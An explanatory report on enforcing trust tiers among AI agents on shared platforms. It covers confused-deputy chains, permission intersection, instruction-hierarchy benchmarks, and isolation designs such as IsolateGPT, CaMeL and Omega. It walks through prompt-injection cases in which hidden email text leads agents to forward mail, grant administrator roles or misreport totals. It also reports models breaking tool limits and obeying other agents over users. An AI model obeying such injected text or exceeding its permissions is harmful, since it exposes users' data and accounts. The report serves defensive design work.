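# Trust tiers for first-party and third-party AI agents on a shared platform

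## What trust tiers are and how a platform enforces them

A trust tier is a class of AI agents that share an upper limit on what they may read, do and call on a platform. An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or booking a payment. Phone operating systems, browsers, clouds and business software suites now run many such agents side by side. The platform's operator builds the first-party agents, and anyone else's are third-party agents. Tiers let an operator give these agents different degrees of trust, but writing a tier down in a document doesn't restrict an agent unless the system enforces it.

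An office suite that holds a company's mail, files and staff accounts might have four agents working in it. The first is the operator's own assistant, which comes with the suite. The second is an expenses agent. It is partner-built, because it comes from an accounting-software firm that has an agreement with the operator and has passed the operator's review. The third prepares accounts for new staff and is customer-built, because the company's IT department made it with the suite's tools. The fourth is a supplier's purchasing agent that occasionally connects over the internet to ask about an unpaid invoice. Nobody at the company chose it, and the operator may know nothing about its maker.

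AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, suggests three tiers: public, internal operational and privileged. The supplier's agent belongs in the public tier, and the partner's and the customer's agents fit the middle one. The operator's own assistant needs more thought. Most operators would put it in the privileged tier by default, but "trusted" has several meanings and only some of them apply to the assistant.

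### What "trusted" can mean

An operator may trust an agent because the operator knows its builder. A digital signature can establish who made the software and that nobody has altered it since. The operator may instead rely on a code review, but a review covers one version on one day, and much of an agent's behaviour comes from its model and the text it reads. Legal accountability gives the operator a company to sue, but this helps only after the damage is done. Observed behaviour is closest to what the operator wants to know, and some proposals use it to set tiers, but a clean record from months without attacks is weak evidence of how an agent will respond to its first hostile message.

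The operator's assistant does well on builder, review and accountability, but it can still go wrong in the same way as the other agents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, gives the standard example, in which a stranger emails hidden instructions and the user's email agent obeys them, collects sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker. This is prompt injection, text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. The attack needs an agent that reads strangers' mail, can reach private data and can send messages out, but it does not depend on who built the agent. A first-party assistant tends to have all of that access, and often more of it than any partner's product.

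Knowing who built an agent can justify raising its ceiling for some tasks, but it doesn't justify skipping the checks. AWS lists implicitly trusting internal agents while guarding only against external ones as an anti-pattern, because one compromised internal agent then has a path to all the others.

### The enforcement points

A limit can be a written rule in a contract, in terms of use or in a model's instructions, but a written rule works only if someone complies. Architectural enforcement applies the limit outside the agent, so it holds whether or not the agent complies. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, classes a model's prompt as a written rule, even though the prompt is part of the software. The model can propose an action, but enforcement needs an independent control that can refuse it. That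 control consults an access rule, which is a machine-checked statement of who may do what. Vendors often call access rules "policies", so they are easily confused with written policies.

The enforcement points check a request from the expenses agent in a fairly fixed order, starting with identity. An agent identity is a credential that belongs to one agent and is distinct from its user's and its host's. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* warns against letting an agent log in with an employee's credentials and against running several agents under one account. Either practice makes it harder to tell who did what and leaves the operator without a separate identity to assign a tier to. The recommended alternative is a token, a signed digital pass, that names both the agent and the employee, so that the mail service receives "the expenses agent, acting for this employee"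 and can apply limits to each. Without such credentials, an operator would have to rely on a clause that requires builders to declare their agents, or on the agent's own description of itself, which an impostor can easily copy.

Once the platform has verified an agent's identity, it still checks whether an access rule allows the particular action requested. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principles of this check for shared computers: check every access to every object, refuse by default, and give each program only the privileges its job requires. The last principle, least privilege, is mainly meant to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it makes sense even where nobody suspects malice.

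For agents, Surapani and colleagues break least privilege down into levels:

- which tools the agent can see at all
- whether the current step needs the tool it has picked
- the details of the call, such as the recipient, the amount or the file path
- how much data goes back to the model
- how much authority a helper agent receives

The expenses agent might pass the coarse checks, since it has a legitimate use for the mail tool, but fail the detailed ones because the recipient is a stranger. The written substitute for these checks is a prompt instruction such as "always ask before deleting", which *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites as the kind of control that a model can override or ignore.

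A check close to the model has the most information about the task but the least control over the outcome, because a call that takes another route bypasses it. A check at the file store is hard to avoid, but the file store often receives only a credential and a command, which don't show whether the user asked for the deletion. Surapani and colleagues conclude that an operator needs several layers of checks, which seems right.

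Some actions bypass permission checks because the agent runs code or opens a network connection directly. Containment limits these actions by running the agent or tool in an environment that restricts the files, network and programs it can reach. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an injection that does little harm inside a tight sandbox could cause a data leak if the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords. A sandbox can stop a command that wipes a disk, but it cannot tell an authorised email from an unauthorised one. An operator who relies instead on the builder's promise that the agent will contact only listed servers is still exposed to mistakes, because a sincere builder can ship a faulty connector, which is a program that offers tools or data to agents, often through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

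The expenses agent may also delegate part of its job to the operator's assistant, which means passing on a task along with some authority to do it. Each such call needs its own check. AWS recommends that every agent's endpoint list the callers that may invoke it, and warns that if network barriers are the only protection, any agent that gets past them can issue instructions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), states the general principle that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next, so access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. A written rule in the assistant's prompt, telling it to accept requests only from approved agents, would leave a language model to work out who wrote a request from its text.

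Logging records an action after it happens, so it can't prevent it. Saltzer and Schroeder compared the idea to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get the papers but the owner will see the damage. They worried that a clever intruder into a computer could hide the damage afterwards, so the log has to be kept where the agent can't write to it. If each agent has its own identity, the log can at least attribute each action to the right agent. The alternative is a written rule that builders must report incidents, which depends on them noticing the incidents and admitting to them.

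Finally, the operator may want to withdraw access. A termination letter ends a partner's right to connect, but the partner's key keeps working until someone disables it. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that when a user loses access to a file while using it, letting them finish may expose the data, while cutting them off may wreck their work. In a chain of agents, a helper can also carry on after its parent has changed plan, and a queued message can go out after the approval behind it has lapsed. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes automatic circuit breakers that cancel active tokens along the whole chain when an agent's reputation score drops suddenly or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour. But a helper may serve several parents, and cancelling all its access would disrupt those that did nothing wrong. One design in Zhou and Zhang's survey therefore keeps a shared agent's access active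 as long as one independent line of authorisation remains valid.

### The confused deputy

Of these points, the call between agents causes the most trouble, for a reason that predates language-model agents by decades. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had a licence to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had a licence for that directory, the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing information.

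The user could not have overwritten that file directly, but the compiler could. The compiler had no way to specify that the debugging output should be written with the user's authority and only the statistics with its own. The system did check the request, but against the compiler's authority instead of the user's. A highly privileged program that a caller induces to use its privileges on the caller's behalf has been called a confused deputy ever since.

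An agent can lead a more powerful agent to do something the user never authorised. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who authorises an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox, where one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment tool then receives a valid credential and makes the payment. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) identifies the same risk wherever a low-privilege agent retrieves outside content, summarises it and forwards it to a more powerful one.

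The condition can also arise without an attacker. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it as a gap in permissions, where the agent uses its own access to get a resource for a user who isn't allowed to access it. In the paper's example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent has access to the personnel database, though the employee does not.

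### Effective permission along a chain of agents

The remedy is to compute what a request may do from everyone involved in it. Let U be the set of things the user may do. Each agent in the chain has a grant G, the permissions that someone gave to that particular agent, and a ceiling T, the most that its tier allows to any agent. The symbol ∩ means "what both sets have in common". For a chain of n agents the effective permission E is:

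E = U ∩ (G₁ ∩ T₁) ∩ … ∩ (Gₙ ∩ Tₙ)

The platform allows an action only if the user and every agent in the chain could take it within their tiers. Adding an agent to the chain therefore never enlarges E, the set of allowed actions.

Suppose an IT administrator asks the partner's expenses agent to collect receipts from her mailbox. A hidden line in one message tells the agent to make an outside account an administrator. The expenses agent has no power to change roles, so it passes the request to the operator's assistant, which has. Five permissions are in play:

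| Permission | User (U) | Partner agent's grant (G₁) | Partner tier's ceiling (T₁) | First-party agent's grant and ceiling (G₂ ∩ T₂) | Effective (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | yes | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Send mail | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Read files | yes | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Delete files | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Change roles | yes | no | no | yes | no |

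A tier's ceiling limits an agent's permissions even when its grant includes more. For example, someone installing a partner's agent might select "delete files" by mistake. The platform then removes that permission because it exceeds the tier's ceiling.

If the assistant acts on its own authority, the chain can reach all five permissions, including "change roles", and the attacker gets an administrator account. Checking the user's permissions as well leaves U ∩ (G₂ ∩ T₂), which is read mail, send mail, read files and change roles. The attack still works because the user is an administrator and also holds "change roles". That permission drops out only when the calculation includes the partner's agent, which reduces E to read mail and read files.

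Existing standards have this problem. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, from the internet standards body IETF, defines how a service swaps one access token for another as a request passes between services. The new token can list earlier parties in the chain, but the receiving service must treat them as "informational only" and leave them out of access decisions. In the example, the service that manages roles would consider the administrator and the assistant but disregard the partner's agent. The standard still permits the intersection, but the server that issues each token has to apply it by narrowing the token's scope before sending it on. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a draft standard from April, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose ways to preserve and validate the path a request took. That would help a platform establish which agents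 belong in the formula, though validating the path does not by itself reduce anyone's authority.

Two recent designs do this narrowing. In Muruaga's, the infrastructure, never the agent, computes the intersection at each step, over resources, types of action and classes of data. *DelegateGuard* (2026) applies a similar rule when an agent delegates. A new grant may not exceed its parent in purpose, data, operations or destinations, and it must permit fewer further handovers. In its example, an agent that summarises confidential contracts may send results to the user and to internal systems. It can create a formatting helper with fewer powers. If it tries to give the helper an outside web address as a destination, the system refuses before the helper's model has received anything.

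The formula treats permissions one at a time, so it misses harmful combinations of permissions that are harmless on their own. For example, an agent that may read confidential files and send external mail can leak the files without breaking either limit. Muruaga addresses this with a list of forbidden combinations that is passed down the chain, where combinations can be added but not removed.

A second gap appears when one agent influences another without calling it. Suppose the expenses agent writes a summary containing a hostile line to a shared file, and the operator's assistant reads it the next day during a new task. The partner's agent is not in that task's call chain, so its limits do not apply. To close this gap, the platform has to track where information came from as well as who is calling. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji and Wu, 2026) does this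 with a graph of information flows between agents and tools, and access rules applied to that graph. Such tracking depends on accurate labels, and a summary that a language model has rewritten is hard to label.

### What the intersection costs

Under the formula, the first-party agent may be better at a task than the partner's agent, but it can't do anything for the partner's agent that the partner's agent isn't authorized to do itself. Hardy's compiler shows the drawback. The intersection would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its own statistics, because the user had no right to write those either. Much of a deputy's usefulness comes from doing things its callers cannot, which this rule forbids outright.

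The same choice arises for ordinary code in the Java programming language. IBM's *Access control exception for Java 2 security* explains that the system checks every caller in the chain and refuses the request if any of them lacks the permission. However, it stops checking once it reaches code marked as privileged, so callers further back need no permission. The mark is convenient, but it reintroduces the confused deputy problem if the privileged code accepts arbitrary requests.

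Exceptions are safer when they are narrow. Suppose the expenses agent has to transfer a departing manager's right to approve claims to her successor, a change of role that E rules out. The operator can build an operation that transfers only that right, between two named employees, after a human has confirmed it. The assistant runs the operation on its own authority, but the caller cannot direct it at an administrator account. Saltzer and Schroeder called this type of construction a protected subsystem, and one of their examples gave access to the average of a set of figures without access to any single figure. Hardy preferred a more general device, the capability, which is an unforgeable reference that both names a file and authorises its use. With capabilities, the user would have given the compiler one for the debugging file, and the compiler would not have written debugging output to the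 billing file.

Someone has to write, test and maintain every such operation, and partners have to wait for the ones they need. The operator decides which ones to build, but its own assistant doesn't need them. Equal-access law in Europe now addresses this situation.

Muruaga's tests of his own system suggest that enforcement makes agents less useful but barely slows them. He inserted the attacker's tool call directly into an agent's run, as if the model had already followed the injected instructions. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with injections, data theft fell from between 75 and 100 per cent to zero, and the authorisation check took 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99 per cent of cases on an idle machine. But the agents' usefulness fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. These are one researcher's results for his own design, which includes other checks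 besides the intersection, so they don't isolate the intersection's effect.

### Why tiers need architecture

A platform needs technical enforcement, even though a contract and a well-written prompt are much easier to put in place. The simplest reason is that a hostile agent ignores rules. The supplier's purchasing agent may really be a thief's, and terms of use won't restrain it. On a platform full of reputable partners, the more common worry is that an agent will be misled. The expenses firm's agent can follow instructions in a stranger's email even while the firm honours every clause of its agreement.

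That happens because language models confuse sources. The user's request, the operator's instructions and the text of a hostile message all reach the model as text, and the Frontier Model Forum traces prompt injection to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Surapani and colleagues accept that training models to rank their sources lowers the rate of unauthorised proposals, and they recommend it as a first filter. But trained models still fail some of the time, and laboratory tests have measured how often. If a limit holds 99 times in 100, an attacker who sends a thousand emails for free can expect about ten to get through.

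Penalties come after the harm. A court can award damages for leaked payroll data but cannot make it secret again, and the person who planted the instruction never signed the contract. The threat of a penalty gives builders a reason to test their agents properly, but it has no effect on a model halfway through a task.

I would not want to oversell architecture on the strength of this, and neither do its advocates.

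Hardy's operating system applied its access rule correctly but still lost the billing file because the rule was wrong. Rules for agents are harder to get right. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent's plan is often incomplete when someone grants it authority, so a tight grant may block the job and a loose one violates least privilege. Asking the user each time does not solve this, because people tire of the prompts and click through them or give blanket approval. Muruaga's guarantees also assume that attackers cannot break into the system that makes the decisions. Still, an operator can find and correct a bad access rule, but cannot control what a stranger writes in an email.

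### What only written rules can reach

Once the expenses agent has legitimately read a receipt, the partner may have a copy on its own servers, where the office suite's permission checks don't apply. Saltzer and Schroeder described controlling information after its release as putting strings on it. Their example was a taxpayer who gives income details to an adviser and does not want them to reach a firm that compiles mailing lists. They found that few computer systems could enforce such limits and that the mechanisms were incomplete, and noted that contracts can supply some of the missing protection. Labels that follow data through a chain of agents extend the operator's control, but only as far as the last component that checks them. After that, whether the partner trains a model on the receipts, sells them or deletes them after 30 days depends on an agreement and on someone auditing it.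 The system can be designed to reduce this risk beforehand, for instance by sending the partner totals instead of whole receipts.

Access rules also cannot settle liability. If a misled expenses agent approves a false claim, the log may show which agent acted and for whom, but the agreement and the law determine whether the partner, the operator or the customer pays. Nor can access rules guarantee quality of service. They can prevent the expenses agent from deleting files, but they cannot make it add up correctly, oblige the partner to repair a fault within a week, or commit the operator to answering the partner's requests as quickly as its own assistant's. The operator can measure all of these and suspend an agent that falls short, but it needs a contract to make the partner improve the agent.

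## Laboratory tests of instructions and isolation

An operator can give the partner's expenses agent less authority than its own assistant in two ways. It can train or instruct the assistant to refuse requests that exceed the partner's authority, or it can separate what each agent can reach, so that such requests fail whatever the assistant decides. The first method relies on a written rule, but training makes that rule considerably stronger than a line in a prompt. Some recent models follow such rules so often in tests that the case for separating access needs to be checked against the test results.

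### How an instruction hierarchy works

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text a language model receives. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked source. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea in 2024 with three ranks: the system message from the company that provides the model, then the user's message, then tool outputs. OpenAI later added a rank for application developers between the system and the user.

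Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI paper, define the rule precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th source, counting from the top. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if this leaves at least one response; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, no response satisfies both instructions, so the model should disregard the user's instruction and refuse. If the user asks for an answer in French, the model can follow both instructions and should answer in French without revealing the PIN.

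This equation describes the right answer, and training makes a language model more likely to give it, but no component of the model computes B. The equation's resemblance to the permission formula for a chain of agents is a little misleading, because on a platform that uses that formula, software computes the result and refuses anything outside it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, has a longer ranking in its October 2025 edition:

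- root: rules in the document itself that nobody can override
- system: rules from OpenAI that can vary between products
- developer: instructions from whoever builds an application on the model
- user: instructions from the person using it
- guideline: defaults that the context can override
- no authority: tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives an example from each end of this list. A user's request to be roasted overrides a default against abuse, but a hard rule blocks a request for help with a bomb. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date the split between root and system to September 2025. The notes on the latest update, from August 2026, mention advice for teenagers and the handling of false premises, but no change to the ranking.

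The label on each message is fairly reliable because the application sets it and the model can't. The model's response to the label is less certain, and OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

Suppose the office suite's operator builds its assistant on an OpenAI model. The operator then ranks as a developer and the employee as a user. Messages from the partner's expenses agent and the supplier's purchasing agent would normally both arrive as tool output, which has no authority, so the ranking doesn't distinguish the partner that passed a review from the unknown supplier.

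A higher-ranked instruction can give a tool's output authority. In one *Model Spec* example, a user tells the model to follow the security procedures on the company's wiki, but an attacker has added an instruction to disable two-factor authentication. The model should stop and ask. Since October 2025, the *Model Spec* has also let a model infer that a tool's output carries some authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. This makes an assistant more useful, but it relies on the model to judge which outputs carry authority.

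Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) similarly ranks Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and users. It assigns these roles by position in the conversation, so another AI agent can be the user. The model should treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information, not as orders.

### Training a model to follow the ranking

A model has to learn the ranking from examples, and good examples are hard to make. If the task itself is difficult, a failure may only show that the model wasn't capable enough. A model may also learn to refuse anything that mentions a password, which protects the password but makes the model useless for a lot of ordinary work.

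Guo and colleagues therefore chose easy tasks, such as including a particular word in a reply or keeping a PIN secret. Each task consists of a high-ranking instruction, a small program that checks the reply, and a blank for the low-ranking message. During training, a second model without safety guardrails fills in the blank, tests the message on the model in training, and revises it based on whether the reply passed, until it runs out of tries. The model in training earns rewards for replies that pass the check. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure.

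The training raised the average score of GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on 16 tests from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, its score rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent, so attackers still succeeded almost 12 per cent of the time against a model trained specifically to resist them. The training hardly changed scores in science and mathematics, but a measure of how much users like the replies fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

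The average score improved, but not every type of conflict did. The model's score rose from 84 to 95 per cent in conflicts between the system message and the user, and from 83 to 95 in conflicts between the developer and the user, but stayed at 86 in conflicts between the system message and the developer. Trust tiers depend most on this last boundary, because in OpenAI's ranking it separates the platform's operator from the outside companies that build on it. These are OpenAI's own results for a single small model, so other models may not show the same pattern.

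*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026) aims to improve training examples. Its method pairs two text-processing instructions and runs a program for each to produce the preferred and rejected replies. All the examples are in English and set a system message against a user message, so the paper uses existing benchmarks to test whether the training carries over to other settings.

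### How often models comply

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the AI security firm HiddenLayer, tested far more models. It ran 32 model configurations through 2,688 scenarios five times each, for about 430,000 runs. In some scenarios, the user asks for something that the system message forbids. In others, the user's request is harmless, and the conflicting instruction is in an email, web page, product description or other text that a tool returns.

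When instructions conflicted, models followed the system message over the user 84.6 per cent of the time on average, but the user over the tool only 69.6 per cent of the time. They passed more than 96 per cent of scenarios without a conflict, so the conflicts caused most of the failures. The table shows how widely results varied among selected models. Its last two columns compare tool scenarios where the system message gave no warning about tool output with those where it gave a detailed warning.

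| Model | System over user (%) | User over tool (%) | No warning (%) | Detailed warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 | 93.7 | 99.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6 | 93.0 | 84.2 | 99.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 | 31.0 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 | 28.6 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 | 63.4 | 76.2 |

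A good score against users doesn't guarantee a good score against tools, as Grok 4.20 shows. An operator also can't rely on a warning in the prompt, which nearly tripled Grok's score but didn't improve Qwen's. Even a warning that works may stop working if a partner changes the model behind its agent.

The failures over tool use are the most relevant to tiers. Models complied 89.5 per cent of the time when the system message forbade one particular tool, but only 53.2 per cent of the time when it forbade all tools. An operator could enforce a total ban completely by not offering the model any tools.

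Claude Opus 4.6 had the strongest result: it never followed a conflicting instruction from a tool in about 9,000 runs. The argument for architecture would be much weaker if every model did this well and the result held outside the laboratory.

There are reasons to doubt that this result would hold. The same model broke the system message's limits on which tools it could call in 18 per cent of tests, so it was better at resisting instructions from untrusted sources than at staying within its own permissions. The attacks also came from fixed templates with four styles of delivery, whereas a real attacker can keep rewriting a message until it works. GPT-5-Mini scored 84.1 per cent on average but 63.8 per cent against people who adapted their attacks, which gives some idea of the difference, although those tests differed in other ways too. Each scenario has a single request from the user, so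 the tests don't cover attacks spread over a long conversation. Because a refusal can count as a pass, a high score does not mean the agent finished its work.

### More than three or four levels

An office suite might need separate trust levels for the operator, the customer's IT department, the employee, reviewed partners, unreviewed partners and strangers, with different rules for each department. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with up to 12 levels in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*. Each instruction had a number, and the prompt began with a rule that lower numbers take priority.

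The test used 853 tasks. In 427, the model had to write a working program while following conflicting instructions about style, such as whether to indent with tabs or spaces. The other 426 adapted instructions from 46 existing agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 42.7 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2 per cent.

Those scores understate how often models followed individual instructions, because a model had to satisfy every winning instruction to pass a task. The coding tasks had six winning instructions on average. A model that got each one right 92 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all six right only about 61 per cent of the time. Errors in the test also lower the scores. Zhang and colleagues estimated from human checks that the attainable score is around 80 per cent or more.

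But models scored between 6.8 and 24.1 percentage points lower on a hard version with 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts than on an easy one with six levels and no conflicts. Levels and conflicts increased together, so the test can't separate their effects, but a real platform that adds levels will probably add conflicts too.

Letting a model reason for longer helps, though it takes more computation on every request. GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks rose from 15.5 per cent with no reasoning to 60.9 per cent at the highest setting. But it was still sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. When the researchers replaced the ranks with scores where the higher number wins, GPT-5.4 lost 8.4 points and Opus 4.6 lost 8. They then changed the scores by up to three without changing their order, and for five of the six models tested, between 8 and 17 per cent of results flipped between pass and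 fail. An operator would consider an access rule that behaved like this broken, since comparing two numbers is one of the simplest things software does.

The prompts contained no attacks, and the researchers assumed that someone trustworthy had assigned the numbers. They acknowledge that an attacker could write a favourable number into a malicious instruction. The platform's architecture would have to remove such labels from incoming text before it reaches the model. They also cite work by Schmotz and colleagues on skill files, packages of instructions that an agent can load. The usual hierarchy cannot distinguish a first-party skill from a third-party one. These tests all predate OpenAI's addition of GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT in July 2026, so newer models may well score higher.

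### When another agent makes the request

A request from another agent is harder to handle than a hostile web page, because agents on a shared platform are supposed to act on each other's requests. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci and colleagues gave models the same harmful commands by different routes and found that models that refused a command from a user could still carry it out when another agent asked.

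For example, the platform might pass the expenses agent's message to the operator's assistant in the user's role, where an employee's request would normally go. The partner's agent would then have the employee's authority, and the assistant could do the wrong thing while following the ranking perfectly. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the message label conferring the misused authority as the compiler's licence did. If the platform labels the message as tool output instead, then under the ranking the assistant should ignore even a legitimate request. The platform needs a label that means "this partner, for this employee, within these limits", and the standard ranking doesn't have one.

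The conflicting instructions in *IH-Benchmark* come from users and tools, so its figures can't show whether a model that resists a hostile email would also resist a polite request from an AI agent it works with.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* does cover delegation in the other direction, when a model hands work to other agents. The model may not create such agents without authorisation, and it must make sure that the agents it uses, and any they use in turn, stay within the scope the user agreed to and obey requests to stop. These are still rules for the model to follow, but the *Model Spec* also suggests recording the scope in a structured form, with fields for permitted tools, maximum cost and a time limit, so that the platform can check and enforce it.

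### Running each app separately: IsolateGPT

The alternative is to assume that some model will follow the wrong instruction and to limit the consequences, for example by restricting tools and network access. The Frontier Model Forum calls such limits deterministic controls, and calls trained obedience and attack detectors probabilistic controls.

Wu and colleagues (2025), in *IsolateGPT*, treat AI apps much as phones treat ordinary ones. Each third-party app runs apart from the others, and a trusted hub handles everything that passes between them. Suppose an employee asks for help with her travel receipts and a meeting with the finance team:

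1. Her request goes to the hub, which works out that it needs the expenses agent and starts it in a compartment with its own model and memory.
2. The expenses agent collects the receipts. It can't read the calendar agent's memory or call the calendar agent directly.
3. When it needs a meeting, it sends the hub a request in a fixed format.
4. The hub asks the employee whether the expenses agent may use the calendar. If she agrees, the hub starts the calendar agent in a second compartment and passes on the request.
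5. The calendar agent's answer returns through the hub.

In a simpler design, one model would read both apps' instructions together, and a line in one app's description could change how the model used the other. IsolateGPT prevents this by never letting the two apps share a model's context. It suits trust tiers well because the hub can identify which app sent each request and apply that app's limits before anything else happens.

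The design isolates apps from each other, so it offers less protection within a single app. A hostile receipt can still mislead the expenses agent, and the agent can still misuse anything the employee has allowed it to reach. The design also relies on the employee to recognise a bad request when the hub shows her one. The hub is the most valuable target on the platform because it can reach every app.

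The design makes tasks slower. An exchange between two apps requires an extra trip through the hub, more work for a model and sometimes a pause while the employee decides. Tasks that involve several apps therefore slow down more than single-app tasks, which is unfortunate because combining apps is a large part of what people want agents for.

### Separating the plan from the data: CaMeL

Within a single task, CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates the user's request from everything the agent reads while carrying it out. According to the Frontier Model Forum, CaMeL turns the user's command into a program in a restricted Python-like language. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and applies access rules before each action.

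Suppose the employee writes, "Add up the hotel bills in my inbox and send the total to my manager." One model is given only this sentence. It writes a program that searches the inbox, extracts the amounts, adds them up, looks up the manager's address in the staff directory and sends the result. A second model reads the emails, but it has no tools and can only return the amounts requested by the program. If an email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, the program has no step for doing so, and the second model can't add one.

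The interpreter also records that the total came from emails and the address from the directory. An access rule can therefore allow the message because the address came from a trusted source, and refuse it if the address came from an email. In effect, CaMeL enforces what is only an instruction to models in the *Model Spec*, that text from a tool has no authority of its own.

Who built an agent matters very little here. A partner's output and a stranger's web page both count as data, and neither can change the plan. An operator could still write rules that treat sources differently, such as accepting payment details from a reviewed partner but not from an email. Ji and Wu's graph of information flows extends this kind of tracking to several agents.

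Some tasks can't be fully planned in advance. If the employee asks the assistant to do whatever her manager's latest email says, nobody can write the plan until someone has read the email. Other tasks need a change of plan when an unexpected result comes back. The operator can refuse these tasks or send them to the employee for approval, but either choice makes the assistant less useful. Muruaga's system, which enforces its limits by other means, had a similar loss of usefulness. Partly for this reason, the Frontier Model Forum suggests adding probabilistic controls, since deterministic ones alone may not balance security and usefulness well.

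CaMeL also can't tell whether the data is true. If a hostile email claimed that a hotel bill was ten times the real amount, the program would add the false figure to the total. Trained models don't fill this gap well. McCauley and colleagues found that when a tool's output contained instructions to misreport information, models resisted only 45.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 94 per cent for instructions to close other people's support tickets. A false total is therefore among the easiest things to get out of a typical model, and it is the kind of harm isolation is least able to catch because no forbidden action takes place. Someone has to check the figure against another source, such as the hotel's records.

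### Isolation from the cloud's operator

Both designs assume that the platform's operator is trustworthy. A company that runs its agent on a competitor's cloud may not want to assume this, because the cloud's operator controls the machines and could in principle read the agent's instructions, memory and customers' data.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that relies on confidential computing, in which the processor protects a program's memory even from whoever runs the machine. Cloud companies already offer confidential virtual machines, which are simulated computers with this protection, but giving one to each agent is slow and wasteful. In the paper's tests, one took about 18 seconds to start, and a server can hold only around 500. The standard protection also doesn't cover the graphics processor, where the language model runs.

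Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine and extends the machine's protection to the graphics processor. Inside the machine, a small monitor has the highest privilege. Below it, an orchestrator manages the agents and checks their actions. The agents and the language model have the lowest privilege, and each agent runs in its own sandbox.

Before an agent starts, Omega records cryptographic fingerprints of its code, model and other components and combines them into a signed report, so that a customer can verify what is running. This is a more exact form of trust in the builder, because it ties a result to particular software, but it doesn't show that the software behaves well. The orchestrator therefore compares every call an agent makes to a tool or another agent with access rules that the agent can't see or change, then forwards or rejects the call.

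The rules can also limit how many times an agent may take an action. One example allows an agent to buy an item from a listed server only once, which blocks a hidden instruction to buy two. The permission formula for a chain of agents cannot express this limit because it records only whether an agent may buy. Another rule requires the user's consent before a money transfer.

Bodea and colleagues report that such rules prevented a range of attacks from a benchmark for connectors, including data theft and misuse of privileges, while the agents kept working. The paper gives a matching rule for each kind of attack, which shows that the rule language can express the right defence. It is less clear whether an operator would have thought of the rule before the attack.

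They also measured speed, using a benchmark of simulated websites and a fairly small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Omega was between 5 and 20 per cent faster per step than running each agent in its own confidential virtual machine. It was 7 per cent slower on average than ordinary virtual machines and 36 per cent slower than containers, a lighter form of separation that doesn't protect against the cloud's operator. Starting an agent took around a tenth of a second, and Omega needed about a tenth of the memory that separate confidential machines would have used.

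These figures slightly overstate Omega's performance. The prototype did not separate privilege levels, although a smaller test suggested that doing so would add at most 0.03 per cent to the running time. The speed comparison also leaves out the time needed to take fingerprints. Verifying the platform takes 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, though Omega can store and reuse most of these results. The evidence that Omega can handle 10,000 agents comes from a simulation.

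A company that runs a valuable agent on a competitor's cloud may find a slowdown of this size acceptable. But Omega protects only against reading and tampering. It doesn't defend against denial of service, so the cloud's operator could still delay or stop a rival's agent.

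## Microsoft: registration and containment of agents and connectors

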